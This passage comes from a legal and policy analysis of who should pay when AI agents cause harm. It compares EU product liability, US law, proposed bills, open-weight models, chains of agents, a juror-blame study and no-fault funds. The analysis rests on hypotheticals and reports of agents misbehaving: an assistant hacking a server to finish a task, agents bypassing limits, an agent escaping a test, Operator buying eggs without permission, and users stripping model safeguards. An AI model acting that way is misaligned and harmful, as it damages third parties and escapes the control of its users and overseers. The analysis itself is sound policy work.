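Each liable company can owe the victim the whole amount, and whoever pays can seek recourse from the others under national law. Neither contracts nor national laws can limit what a company owes a victim, but contracts can limit recourse between companies. The directive expressly allows a small software supplier and a manufacturer using its software to agree that the manufacturer will not seek recourse from the supplier. It does not similarly protect a small company like Y, whose contract with a powerful developer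 might prevent it from recovering anything. If Y then goes bankrupt and victims cannot recover from anyone else, member states may pay them from a compensation scheme, preferably one that doesn't use public money.

### Proof and defences

Victims still have to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link. Once they present enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it holds. This can include new documents that the company has to compile from its records. If the company fails to disclose this evidence, the court presumes the product was defective.

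Courts also presume a defect if the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. The directive's example of an obvious malfunction is an exploding glass bottle. An assistant that breaks into a server when its user asks for a gym class seems comparable.

When technical complexity would make proof excessively difficult, victims need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. They do not have to explain how the AI system works. This would ease the problem of proof that worried some members of IMDA's working group. The company can still rebut any of these presumptions.

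A manufacturer can defend itself by proving that the defect probably arose after it placed the product on the market. That defence mostly fails for software, because a manufacturer that can send updates still controls the product. Y would stay liable for defects in its own updates and for failing to supply the updates needed to keep the assistant safe.

There is a separate defence for defects that nobody could have discovered. Y would have to prove that even the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible to anyone was insufficient to find the defect. What Y itself knew is irrelevant. The special limits for updates do not apply to this defence, but its time frame has a similar effect. Suppose Y launches an assistant in January 2027 and researchers publish a way to detect this kind of defect in June. If the assistant breaks into a server in September, while Y still controls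 its updates, Y should not be able to rely on what was unknown in January. (The article refers to the time of launch "or" the period of control, which gives Y some room to argue. The recital explaining the defence mentions only the period of control.)

For an agent, whether the defence succeeds may depend on how the court describes the defect. The defence probably fails if the court describes it as a tendency to bypass limits to finish a task, because engineers already know that agents sometimes do this, as the agent in IMDA's bug-fix example did. The defence has a better chance if the court describes the defect as this assistant's tendency to attack this cloud provider, which perhaps nobody could have discovered. Member states can keep existing laws that remove the defence, or remove it for particular kinds of product in the public interest.

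### What Alice's victims would recover in the EU

Suppose Y sold the assistant in the EU after the new rules took effect, and a court finds it defective. The directive compensates only individuals, and only for death or injury, property damage, and destroyed or corrupted data. The first two losses below come from Alice's case, and the rest are variations on it.

| Loss | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
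| Z's downtime and financial loss, $40,000 | No | Z is a company |
| Losses to identity thieves, $60,000 | No | A leak does not destroy data, and purely financial loss does not count |
| A family's photos, erased from Z's servers | Yes | The family can claim the cost of restoring them, unless a free backup exists |
| A freelancer's work files, erased from Z's servers | No | The directive excludes data used for professional purposes, even in part |
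| Medically certified psychological harm after the leak | Yes | It counts as personal injury, if the victim can prove the cause |
| Alice's payment for a class she did not want | No | The loss is purely financial |

So even if Y admitted the defect, the directive would not make it pay any of the $100,000.

The exclusions make some sense for a law designed to protect people's health and property, and the one for professional data is meant to prevent too many lawsuits. But agents work mainly with accounts, bookings and payments, so much of the harm they cause will be financial. *Agents IA* (2026), from the French news site ActuIA, gives the example of JPMorgan, which makes customers bear the losses from its AI agent. A bank that sells an agent under its own brand would be liable under the directive if a defect in the agent injured someone, but not if it only lost a customer's money.

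Victims keep any claims they have under other laws. People whose data leaked could claim under data protection law if they can show that somebody broke it. Z would again have to prove negligence, which is difficult. Product liability law in Singapore would give these victims no more help, because it covers only narrow categories and excludes losses from AI. IMDA's group thought broader rules could help consumers but advised further study before any legislation.

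The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive would have eased the burden of proof in negligence claims, let courts request evidence from AI providers and created a conditional presumption of causation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and formally withdrew it in October 2025, as EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) confirms.

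In October 2026, members of the European Parliament argued about whether to revive it. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialists and Greens wanted AI companies to be liable like other manufacturers. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the EU's AI Act already provides a full rulebook. But the act imposes safety duties and fines, and does not give Z a right to compensation.

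Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, also wanted liability to cover testing and development. Under the current directive, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. If an agent escaped from a test and damaged someone's computer, the victim might therefore have no product liability claim.

### Product liability for AI in the United States

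American product liability is mainly state law, and courts have not settled whether software is a product. The Restatement, an influential summary of the law that the American Law Institute published in 1998, defines products as tangible personal property and other things that people distribute and use in a similar way. Courts have generally refused to treat the ideas in a book as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims against the AI companion service Character.AI to proceed, but only where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its chatbots expressed. That distinction would help Alice's victims, since breaking into a server does not express ideas.

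They would also have to show a defect in the assistant's design. Many states use a risk-utility test, under which a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk without imposing too great a burden. This test resembles the Learned Hand test, so the burden of approval steps could defeat a strict liability claim as well as a negligence claim. Their best chance is to propose a less burdensome alternative, such as software that blocks risky actions when the user can't be reached.

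California also lets victims argue that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. If they rely on risks and benefits instead, and show that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. But American product liability generally excludes purely financial loss, so proving a defect might not be enough to recover Z's $40,000 or the identity theft losses.

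California also has a law specifically about AI, AB 316 (section 1714.46 of the Civil Code), which took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition narrow but targeted. Defendants can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or blame somebody else.

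In Alice's case, AB 316 would stop Y from arguing in its defense that the agent broke in by itself. Y could still argue that the break-in was not foreseeable, which is much the same defense. The law creates no new right to compensation, so Z would still have to prove negligence or a defect. The ban also covers Alice because she used the agent. If Z sued her, she could not blame the agent's autonomy, but she could point to her instructions and to the two companies' greater share of fault.

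### When a company discovers a problem

Suppose Y's engineers discover, before Alice's case, that the assistant sometimes breaks into other systems. In a negligence claim, a memo about the discovery could badly hurt Y's defense, because it would show that Y knew of the risk. Such knowledge does less harm to Y's defense under strict liability, because Y is liable for a defect whether or not it has found it. Y also cannot claim that a defect was undiscoverable merely because it never looked. It therefore has good reason to test the assistant and fix what it finds.

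The European directive imposes no duty to warn, recall or update, so those duties have to come from other laws. Under the EU's General Product Safety Regulation, a manufacturer that has reason to believe its consumer product is dangerous must correct the danger, warn consumers and notify the authorities. The regulation concerns health and safety, so it applies more readily to an overheating charger than to an agent that leaks documents.

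Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of digital products to report security vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, as well as severe security incidents. According to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026), a company must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a full notification within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a vulnerability, or within a month for a severe incident. But the agent in Alice's case attacked Z's servers, so Y might argue that the security of its own product was never affected. Under the act, notifying does not by itself increase a company's liability, but victims may still use the facts in the report.

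Under the directive, a court cannot find the old assistant defective merely because Y later released a better version. If a user negligently ignores a safety update, the court can reduce that user's compensation, which gives Y a reason to send updates and explain why they matter. Outsiders have no update to install, so the court cannot reduce their compensation on this ground.

Recalls are riskier for Y because a court can consider a recall, or another safety measure by the company or a regulator, as evidence of a defect. A recall alone does not create a presumption of defect, but Y still has some reason to present an urgent fix as a routine improvement.

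Y's internal review of an incident would also be relevant evidence, and the directive gives honest investigations no special protection. It does protect trade secrets and legally privileged documents, which may encourage Y to have lawyers run the investigation. A company can disclose only the records it has, and a missing log creates a presumption of defect only if another law required the log. Otherwise, a company that recorded little may be better off in court than one that recorded everything, although the lower standard of proof in complex cases reduces this advantage.

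Time limits give companies another incentive to stay quiet about defects. A victim has three years to sue, starting when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The right to compensation usually expires ten years after the product reached the market, even if the victim never learned of the defect. A company that announces a defect therefore invites claims it might have avoided by concealing the defect until that right expired.

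In the United States, the Restatement recognises a duty to warn after a sale if a reasonable seller would do so. This depends partly on how serious the risk is and whether the seller can identify and reach the people in danger. Y can email its subscribers, but it has no list of the servers that its agents might break into. The duty to recall is much narrower and generally arises only when a law or regulator requires a recall, or when a company starts one voluntarily and carries it out carelessly. Federal rules give makers of consumer products 24 hours to report certain hazardous defects to the Consumer Product Safety Commission, but Congress designed that system for physical goods.

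Federal Rule of Evidence 407 protects companies that make repairs. If Y adds a software block the day after the break-in, victims suing in federal court cannot use it as evidence of negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. They can use it for other purposes, such as rebutting a claim by Y that the block was impossible. The rule applies only to measures taken after the injury in the lawsuit. If an unpatched assistant breaks into another server a month later, the new victim may be able to use the block as evidence. Courts also commonly hold that the rule does not cover internal investigations and reports, so Y could have to hand over the analysis that led to the block even if the block itself is inadmissible.

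California's own courts give even less protection. The state's rule excludes later repairs as evidence of negligence, but in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) the state supreme court declined to apply it to strict product liability. The court thought it unrealistic that a mass producer would leave a product unrepaired and risk many more lawsuits just to keep one improvement out of evidence. That reasoning is persuasive for repairs, which reduce the company's future liability, but less so for a detailed public report, because much of the benefit goes to other companies and their customers while the company's own victims gain evidence against it.

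## Proposals for AI agent liability and whom they make responsible

Under existing American law, the victims in Alice's case might recover nothing. The main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent breaks into a server on its own. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that current law might hold nobody liable for an agent's act, even if a person could be prosecuted for doing the same thing (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Lawmakers and campaigners have responded with proposals that differ on who should be responsible and whether reasonable care should protect that party.

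| Proposal | Who is responsible | What triggers liability | Does reasonable care protect them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH Act (model bill for US states, July 2026) | Developers of the largest models | Catastrophic harm caused by a model | No |
| CLAIM Act (House discussion draft, October 2026) | Developers | Harm caused by their agents | No |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Senate bill, announced October 2026) | Developers and operators | Hacking by an agent | Yes for developers; operators must have known of the danger |
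| RISE Act (Senate bill, June 2025) | Professionals who use AI in their work | Errors in professional services | Developers are immune if they publish certain documents and are not reckless |
| SB 813 (California bill, as proposed in 2025) | Developers | Injury or property damage | Certification by an approved body gives developers a defence |

Which companies count as "developers" varies by bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*, a product liability bill from 2025, defines a developer as anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI product. That would include Company Y, which built Alice's assistant on another company's model. The ARCH Act would exclude Y unless Y had also trained a very large model.

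### Strict liability for developers

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, wrote the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm (ARCH) Act* for state legislatures to adopt. The act would classify developing and releasing the most advanced models as an abnormally dangerous activity, a legal category that includes blasting. Anyone who carries on such an activity must pay for the harm it causes, however careful they were. Victims would also not have to prove a defect, which product liability requires.

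The bill applies to companies that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run and that control a general-purpose model capable of catastrophic harm. Harm is catastrophic if it includes at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion in property damage within twelve months. If several such companies contributed to a model, they are jointly and severally liable, so a victim can claim the whole amount from any of them. Deployers, users, universities and companies that build products on the model are not liable under the bill, although other laws still apply to them.

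Alice's victims lost $100,000, far below the act's $1 billion threshold, so it would not help them. Even if the same flaw caused similar break-ins all over the country, it would take more than 10,000 of them in a year to pass the threshold, and a court might not count money lost to identity thieves as property damage. If one developer's models kill 99 people in a year, the families have to rely on ordinary law, but a 100th death brings the whole group under strict liability. The first families might therefore wait months to learn which rule covers them.

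The act does not cap compensation, but it caps the civil penalties a state attorney general can seek at $5 million per violation, except when the harm involves critical infrastructure. It does not require developers to report incidents or carry insurance. Without an insurance requirement, victims of a very large disaster would depend on the developer's own wealth.

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that victims cannot prove negligence when only a few companies have the evidence about design, training and safety choices. Its comparison of AI with blasting, which courts treat as an abnormally dangerous activity subject to strict liability, is more debatable. Courts usually reserve that category for activities that are not in common use, and hundreds of millions of people use AI models. The institute can reply that very few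 companies train them, and a legislature can create the category by statute regardless.

On 7 October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft with a much wider reach. Its full name is the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, adds that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue. Z and the people whose data leaked are third parties, so this proposal addresses their problem most directly. How much they would recover depends on which losses the final text covers. If it excluded purely financial loss, as the EU's product liability directive does, they could establish the developer's liability and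 still recover nothing.

Weil has argued since 2024 for strict liability for the most advanced AI, partly because negligence law makes a company pay only when a victim can point to a specific precaution that the company should have taken. Suppose again that Y expects break-ins to cost outsiders $2 million a year, and that its engineers know of a redesign that would halve those losses for $500,000 a year. Skipping the redesign would be negligent under the Learned Hand test, since the redesign costs less than the $1 million of harm it would prevent each year. But to prove negligence, Z would have to find out that the redesign was possible, and perhaps only Y's engineers know. Under strict liability, Y would have to pay for the harm whether or not it was negligent. The redesign would therefore save Y $500,000 a year, which gives Y a reason to adopt it even if no outsider knows it is possible.

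Negligence cases also rarely examine whether a company should have released a product at all. If Y earns $1.5 million a year from an assistant that costs outsiders $2 million, strict liability gives it a reason to withdraw the assistant or restrict what it can do. Weil would add punitive damages for risks too large to insure. Desai, in *‘Strict liability’*, defends strict liability as fair because it moves the risk from the public to the companies that hope to profit from AI.

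Strict liability is hardest to defend when somebody uses a model to commit a crime. The Future of Life Institute's example of catastrophe is a model that helps someone develop a bioweapon, and its bill makes no exception for misuse. A developer can train a model to refuse such requests, but it cannot anticipate every way users will get around the refusals. Making the developer pay for all the resulting harm treats it as an insurer against other people's crimes. That is easier to accept for harms as large as those the ARCH Act covers, which the criminal could never pay for, than for a small fraud.

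### Liability for developers without reasonable safeguards

Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Chris Murphy (Democrat) announced a bill on liability for AI agents on 1 October 2026, the day after a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, reports that it would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the hacking law that requires intent. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack. Operators would be liable if they knew their agent would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could prosecute both, and Murphy said executives might go to prison.

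The existing hacking law lets victims sue over losses of at least $5,000 in a year, which can include revenue lost because a service was down. If the bill keeps these provisions, Z could claim its $40,000 without having to argue about whether software is a product. It is less clear whether the identity theft victims could claim, because courts have tended to read the law's definition of loss as covering damage to computers and the cost of responding to it.

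But Z would still have to prove that the safeguards were unreasonable. It could probably show that the developer should have known about the agent's hacking ability, since leading developers test their models for it. Showing that a better safeguard was possible would be much harder, for the same reasons as in an ordinary negligence claim. The bill removes the need to prove that a human intended to hack, but victims still bear their losses if everyone took reasonable care. Alice would not be liable as an operator, because she did not know that her agent might break into anything.

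The bill also covers only hacking. It would give a customer no claim against an agent's deletion of their records if the agent used valid permissions, even though this may do more damage than Alice's agent did.

### Immunity in return for audits or disclosure

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes an approach in which lawmakers offer companies immunity from liability if they accept outside audits or disclose how they build and test their systems. Companies that fear lawsuits have a reason to say little about their products' weaknesses. Immunity removes this fear, so in principle companies can be fully open, and auditors and customers can catch problems before anyone gets hurt.

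Haykel also describes a case from February 2025, when OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 of a Washington Post reporter's money on eggs without asking permission, despite safeguards OpenAI had built to make it ask. Haykel concludes that agents may cause harm even when nobody was grossly negligent in designing them. Supporters of immunity could cite the case as evidence that lawsuits would punish companies that were trying to be careful, and supporters of strict liability could use it to argue that fault rules would leave many victims unpaid.

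Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed limited immunity for AI developers in the RISE Act. According to PYMNTS, the bill would replace differing state rules with one federal standard for AI used in professional work. Lummis argued that current law exposes developers to legal risk even when trained, licensed professionals use their tools responsibly. To qualify for immunity, a developer would have to publish documents that explain how its model should behave and where it is known to fail, and update them within 30 days of discovering an important new failure. A developer would lose the immunity for reckless or deliberate misconduct.

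Suppose an accountant's agent sends a client's tax records to a stranger. The accountant would be liable to the client, and the developer would be immune if it had published what the act requires. This is reasonable if the accountant understands the documents, can supervise the agent and carries malpractice insurance. Alice's case involves no such professional. If lawmakers extended the same immunity to consumer assistants, Alice or Z would bear the loss, and neither could make much use of a document about the model's known failures.

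State Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, as first proposed, relied on auditors instead. Private bodies approved by the state would set safety standards and certify the developers that met them. Certification would be voluntary, but certified developers would gain a defence against lawsuits over injury or property damage. This could reward more care than lawsuits would, because auditors examine every certified model, while courts examine only those that have hurt someone. But developers would choose and pay their certifier, so a lenient body could attract more customers. A certified agent can still break into a server, and the developer's immunity would leave the victims to bear the loss unless somebody else compensated them. Haykel suggests looking for ways to combine immunity, liability and no-fault compensation.

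### Lawsuits in place of new rules

The Trump administration prefers liability to regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Stanciuc reports that Bessent and former White House AI czar David Sacks think existing liability laws work better than new rules.

A serious argument for liability is that regulators need to know which precautions work to write good safety rules, and with agents that knowledge is changing every few months. Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the companies, which know their own systems best, and costs them little if their agents do no harm.

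However, this argument works only if liability rules make the creators pay, and existing American law often requires proof of fault, intent or a defect. Bessent's description fits Trahan's draft better than the law Bessent was defending. Weil's *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (October 2026) argued that lawmakers would first have to change the rules. Rossini's *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (2026) likewise finds that essential gaps remain, especially for model developers. Hawley has proposed to fill one of these gaps, but his call for new AI regulation conflicts with the White House and much of the Republican party (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026).

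Lawsuits also do little to stop a harm or to warn people about it. The administration seems to recognize this. On 9 October 2026, its new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents with their models and fix any harm, and warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". This instruction is close to a rule, but no statute backs it. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, had told senators at the rogue-agent hearing that current law does not require AI companies to report when somebody hacks their most advanced models or a hostile power exploits them.

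Congress has dealt with these duties in separate bills. The Great American AI Act, another discussion draft on which Trahan worked, would require large developers to report safety incidents to federal and state regulators and submit to outside audits (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *Frequently Asked Questions*, 2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would require top AI companies to report incidents and build ways to shut down or slow their models (Politico, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*, 2026). A company could meet all these requirements and still owe Z nothing, so they complement a liability law but cannot replace it.

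Federal legislation could also weaken state liability laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that combines a duty of care for AI companies with an override of state AI laws. Depending on its wording, the override might block a state from adopting the ARCH Act, and a federal duty of care would make fault an issue again.

### Four tests for choosing the responsible party

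To assign the duty to repair in advance, a lawmaker has to choose who will bear it. Four tests help with the choice: whether the party controls the agent, so it can prevent harm and stop it; whether it has information about what happened, so it can warn people and correct the cause; whether it can pay victims what they are owed; and whether victims can identify it, so they know where to send a claim.

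The parties in Alice's case score very differently.

| Party | Control | Information | Ability to pay | Can Z identify it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the model and may be able to cut off access | Knows how the model behaved in tests | Probably the highest | Unlikely, since an intrusion need not reveal the model |
| Tool provider | Runs the browser tool but does not choose the actions | Sees little of the agent's purpose | Unknown | Unlikely |
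| Company Y | Sets tools, permissions and approval steps, and can halt the agent | Can keep a full log of each action | May be too small for a large claim | Yes, if the agent carries a traceable identity |
| Alice | Gives instructions | Knows what she asked for | The lowest | Perhaps, if the agent used her account |

Y has the most control and information and is the easiest company to trace, but it may not have enough money to pay for the harm. One solution is to make Y responsible first and require it to carry insurance. Another is to make the developer liable as well, so that victims can claim compensation from the developer if Y goes bankrupt.

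The AI LEAD Act would make developers liable in a different way. Company Y would count as a developer, while a business that merely used Y's assistant would count as a deployer. Deployers would be liable for unauthorised modifications or misuse. National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains that deployers could ask a court to dismiss the claim against them if the developer is available and solvent. A victim could therefore start by suing the company they know about, and that company could leave the case only if the developer was able to pay.

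Lawmakers can also improve a party's score on a test. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act was introduced in July 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) and grew out of a draft about computer-use agents. According to FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents*, the draft would require providers like Y to register with the Federal Trade Commission and keep real-time records that the user can review. Registration would make it easier for Z to trace the agent to Y, as long as the agent showed its registration to the services it visited. The records would also help, but the draft gives them to the user, so Z would need a right to see them.

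### Open-weight models

Suppose instead that the developer had released its model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download. Alice's nephew runs a copy on his own computer, connects it to free agent software and books classes for her, so Company Y is not involved. The developer cannot halt the copy or check what it did. The nephew can do both, but he has little money, and Z may never find him.

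Before release, the developer controls how the model is trained, which safeguards it includes and whether its weights are published. After publication, other people can remove the safeguards. This difference in control is an argument for judging the developer by its decision to release and for giving it less responsibility for what others do with the model later.

The ARCH Act makes a compromise of this kind. A developer that releases weights is strictly liable for catastrophic harm from any copy or modified version, but only if the harm was reasonably foreseeable and occurred within five years of the release. Developers can contest whether the harm was foreseeable, much as they can in a negligence case. But they could hardly argue that they didn't foresee somebody removing a model's safeguards, because this practice is well known.

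The act is more lenient toward someone who removes a model's safeguards than toward the model's original developer. Somebody who modifies an open-weight model but has never done a training run above the 10²⁶ threshold is not a frontier developer, and so has no liability under the act. The original developer would have to pay the victims and could not use the act's contribution rules to recover anything from the person who made the model dangerous. Other laws would still apply to that person, but claims under them might again be hard to prove, and the person might be unable to pay. A better rule would let the original developer recover from anyone who deliberately removed a safeguard.

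Under the Hawley-Murphy bill, courts would consider whether the developer implemented reasonable safeguards, but it is unclear what is reasonable for an open-weight model, since any user can switch the safeguards off. If courts accepted safeguards that worked only on the unmodified model, victims of modified copies would get nothing from the developer. Few companies could release weights at all if courts required safeguards that nobody could remove. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, arguing that these models strengthen defences and transparency.

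Even a well-designed liability rule may not lead to any payment. A British security company got Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model to give dangerous advice, but Moonshot is based in China. An American court could order a foreign developer to pay, but the developer might have no assets within the court's reach. For small harms from open-weight models, often no party will pass all four tests, and a public or industry fund may be the only realistic payer.

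### Chains of agents from several companies

Agents increasingly delegate to other agents. Suppose Alice's assistant asks a booking company's agent to reserve the class, and that agent asks a payment company's agent to obtain her card details. The payment company's agent breaks into Z. If each agent runs on a different developer's model, the break-in involves six companies, three that provide the agents and three that developed the models.

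Control and information are now divided among the companies. Each may have logged only its own agent's actions and the messages it received, and Z can see only the last agent in the chain. Charles (2026) warns in *The Real Problem with AI Might Be a Legal One* that when several systems contribute to a decision, the evidence needed to connect the harm to somebody's carelessness may never have been recorded.

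That is a good reason to make the company whose agent took the harmful step pay first. Z has the best chance of identifying that company, and its agent was the last one that could have refused. The rule would also encourage companies to make their agents check instructions from other agents. If Y's assistant misled the payment company's agent, for instance by claiming that Z had given permission, it would be unfair for the payment company to bear the whole cost. It should then be able to recover money from Y, but it needs Y's logs to do so. Lawmakers could encourage logging by presuming against a company that kept no records.

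Warner's draft addresses the problem earlier. It would bar a provider from handing its authority to another company's agent without the user's specific consent, so Alice would at least know which companies were involved. The ARCH Act's "chain of development" would not help much here, since it traces how developers built a model and does not cover how separate companies' agents worked together.

Involving more companies also makes it more likely that one of them cannot pay. Suppose a court finds Y 50 per cent at fault, the booking company 30 per cent and the payment company 20 per cent, and Y is bankrupt. If each company owes only its own share, the victims recover $50,000 of their $100,000. Under joint and several liability, they can collect all $100,000 from the payment company. It could recover $30,000 from the booking company, but would still pay $70,000 despite being only 20 per cent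 at fault. Joint and several liability therefore puts Y's unpaid $50,000 on the companies that were partly at fault instead of on the victims.

### Where jurors put the agent's share of the blame

When American courts divide responsibility by percentages, jurors often set the percentages. Some jurors may want to blame the AI agent, which cannot pay. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whom jurors blame instead once they learn that the law does not allow them to blame the agent.

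The researchers recruited 199 people in the United States online and gave each of them two of four scenarios. In these scenarios, scammers use AI to fake a kidnapping, an AI system's diet plan harms the user's friend, an unpublished manuscript leaks through an AI system, or an AI system deletes data from a shared server. Participants first assigned percentages of fault to the victim, the user, the AI system and the company behind it. The study calls this company the deployer, although its role is closer to Company Y's. Participants then learned that an AI system is not a legal person and divided the fault again among the other three. Finally, they learned some of the legal rules that convert fault into amounts owed, saw the results on a calculator and divided the fault a third time.

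Of the 190 participants who passed an attention check in both scenarios, 69 (36 per cent) blamed the AI system in at least one. Participants blamed it more often when the company had contributed to the harm. They assigned it some blame in 37 per cent of the judgments about the deleted data and in under 10 per cent of those about the diet plan. Participants who attributed more of a mind to AI systems were at most slightly more likely to blame them.

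In the manuscript case, one participant first gave the victim 10 per cent of the fault, the company 40, the user 35 and the AI system 15. When the AI system no longer had a share, the same participant gave the victim 25 per cent, the company 30 and the user 45. The company's share would have risen to 55 per cent if it had taken over the AI system's share. If a victim's compensation falls by the victim's own share of fault, this participant's change of mind would cost the victim $15,000 on a loss of $100,000.

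Nguyen and colleagues call this blame leakage and measure it in two ways. The first compares people's answers with a result in which the company takes on all of the AI system's blame. By this measure, blame leaked in 71 of 97 judgments (73 per cent). It went only to the user in 31, only to the victim in 23 and to both in 17. But some people may have raised everyone's share in proportion to cover the AI system's share. By the second measure, which allows for this, blame leaked in 26 of 95 judgments (27 per cent). The lower figure is better evidence that people actively shifted blame away from the company. The higher figure matters more for who pays, because a proportional increase also raises the victim's and the user's shares.

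The participants decided alone from short written descriptions, whereas real jurors hear evidence and argue with each other. The victims and users in the scenarios had also done something they could be blamed for, which would mostly not be true of Z and the people whose data leaked, so the exact percentages may not carry over to a courtroom. But the direction of the results is a problem for any rule that divides payment by fault. If the agent's share goes to Alice, the victims can collect that part only from her, and she may not have the money.

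Nguyen and colleagues recommend joint and several liability for companies and users that deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. A victim could then collect the user's share of the damages from a company that was also at fault. Of 58 judgments that had given the company no fault, only two changed to give it some after participants learned about this rule. There was no sign of a large effect in which jurors invent fault to make sure the victim gets paid, but the sample was too small to rule out a modest one.

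Joint and several liability does not help when blame shifts to the victim, and this shift alone occurred in about a quarter of the judgments that had blamed the AI system. A rule that automatically added the agent's share of fault to its provider's would solve both problems. Courts already add an employee's share to the employer's under vicarious liability. Strict liability goes further, because the provider's duty to pay no longer depends on how much fault a jury assigns to it.

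### One party pays first

The Singapore discussion paper on responsibility for AI agents raised another option, in which one party pays the victim first and then seeks contributions from the others. This option separates the question of whether the victim gets paid from that of how the companies share the cost, which a lawsuit usually combines.

In Alice's case, the law might name Y as the first payer. Z and the people whose data leaked would only have to prove that Y's agent broke in and what this cost them. Once Y had paid, it could ask the developer and the tool provider to contribute. These companies, which have logs, engineers and lawyers, would then argue over the difficult question of what went wrong inside the model, without making Z wait for the result.

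Joint and several liability also lets a victim collect everything from one company, but the victim first has to prove that the company is liable. Naming a payer in advance removes that step, and the named company knows before deployment that it needs insurance. But victims then depend on one company, which may run out of money before it recovers anything from the developer. The law would therefore need to require insurance or let victims turn to the next company when the first one fails to pay.

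The option also works only if Y can obtain contributions. A developer with far more money could drag out the dispute until Y settled for less. Quick arbitration and a duty to hand over records would reduce that advantage.

### Indemnity clauses

Contracts can undo all of these arrangements through indemnity clauses, in which one party promises to cover another's liability. Suppose the law makes the developer pay Alice's victims $100,000, but the developer's standard contract requires Y to reimburse it. The victims receive their money, and Y bears the loss. If Y's terms of use make Alice indemnify Y, the loss can pass to her, even though she has the least money of the three and the developer has the most.

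Y can also lose its right to a contribution from the developer by signing it away in a contract. In both situations the outsiders may be paid in full, so nobody outside the companies has much reason to object. But a developer that never pays for its model's failures has less reason to fix the model, and Y cannot retrain it.

The ARCH Act voids any clause that makes someone other than a frontier developer cover a frontier developer's liability under the act, even if the parties signed it after the harm. It also bars terms of service from limiting a victim's remedies or forcing the victim into arbitration. One frontier developer can still indemnify another, which seems reasonable, since both can test models and negotiate. The AI LEAD Act also has a title on unconscionable limits to liability, and a discussion draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn, which the law firm Barnes & Thornburg has analysed,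 would make unreasonable limits unenforceable.

The ARCH Act's ban covers only liability that the act creates, so contracts about smaller harms like Alice's would stand. A general law would need a similar ban for every party it protects, including small providers with a right to contributions. It should still allow indemnities that run the other way, such as a large developer's promise to cover its customers' losses, because they put the cost on the party that controls the model and can best afford to pay.

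A developer that could no longer use indemnity clauses might charge Y more for the model. Y would probably still be better off, because it would know the price in advance rather than face a sudden $100,000 bill. The developer would also keep the savings from making its model safer.

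## No-fault compensation funds and insurers that pay first

When the law names one company to pay victims first, that company may run out of money and leave them unpaid. A no-fault scheme spreads this risk by collecting contributions from many companies in advance. Governments have run such schemes for injured workers for more than a century, and for vaccine injuries and oil spills for decades.

### From contribution to recourse

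Most of these schemes follow the same steps. Companies or the public pay contributions, usually as a tax on each unit sold, a levy on wages or an insurance premium. After a harm, the victim files a claim. An official, a judge or an insurer then decides whether the scheme covers this kind of harm and whether the covered activity caused it. If the claim succeeds, the scheme pays, either on a fixed scale or according to the actual loss. The payer may then be able to recover the money from whoever was responsible, although some schemes give up most of this right so that companies know in advance what they will owe.

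| Scheme | Who contributes | What the claimant must show | Can the claimant still sue? | Recourse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US vaccine programme | Manufacturers, through a tax on each dose | A listed injury within a set time, or proof that the vaccine caused it | Only after going through the programme first | Minor; the tax covers the cost |
| New Zealand accident scheme | Employers, workers, vehicle owners and taxpayers | An injury from an accident or from medical treatment | Not for compensation | Almost none |
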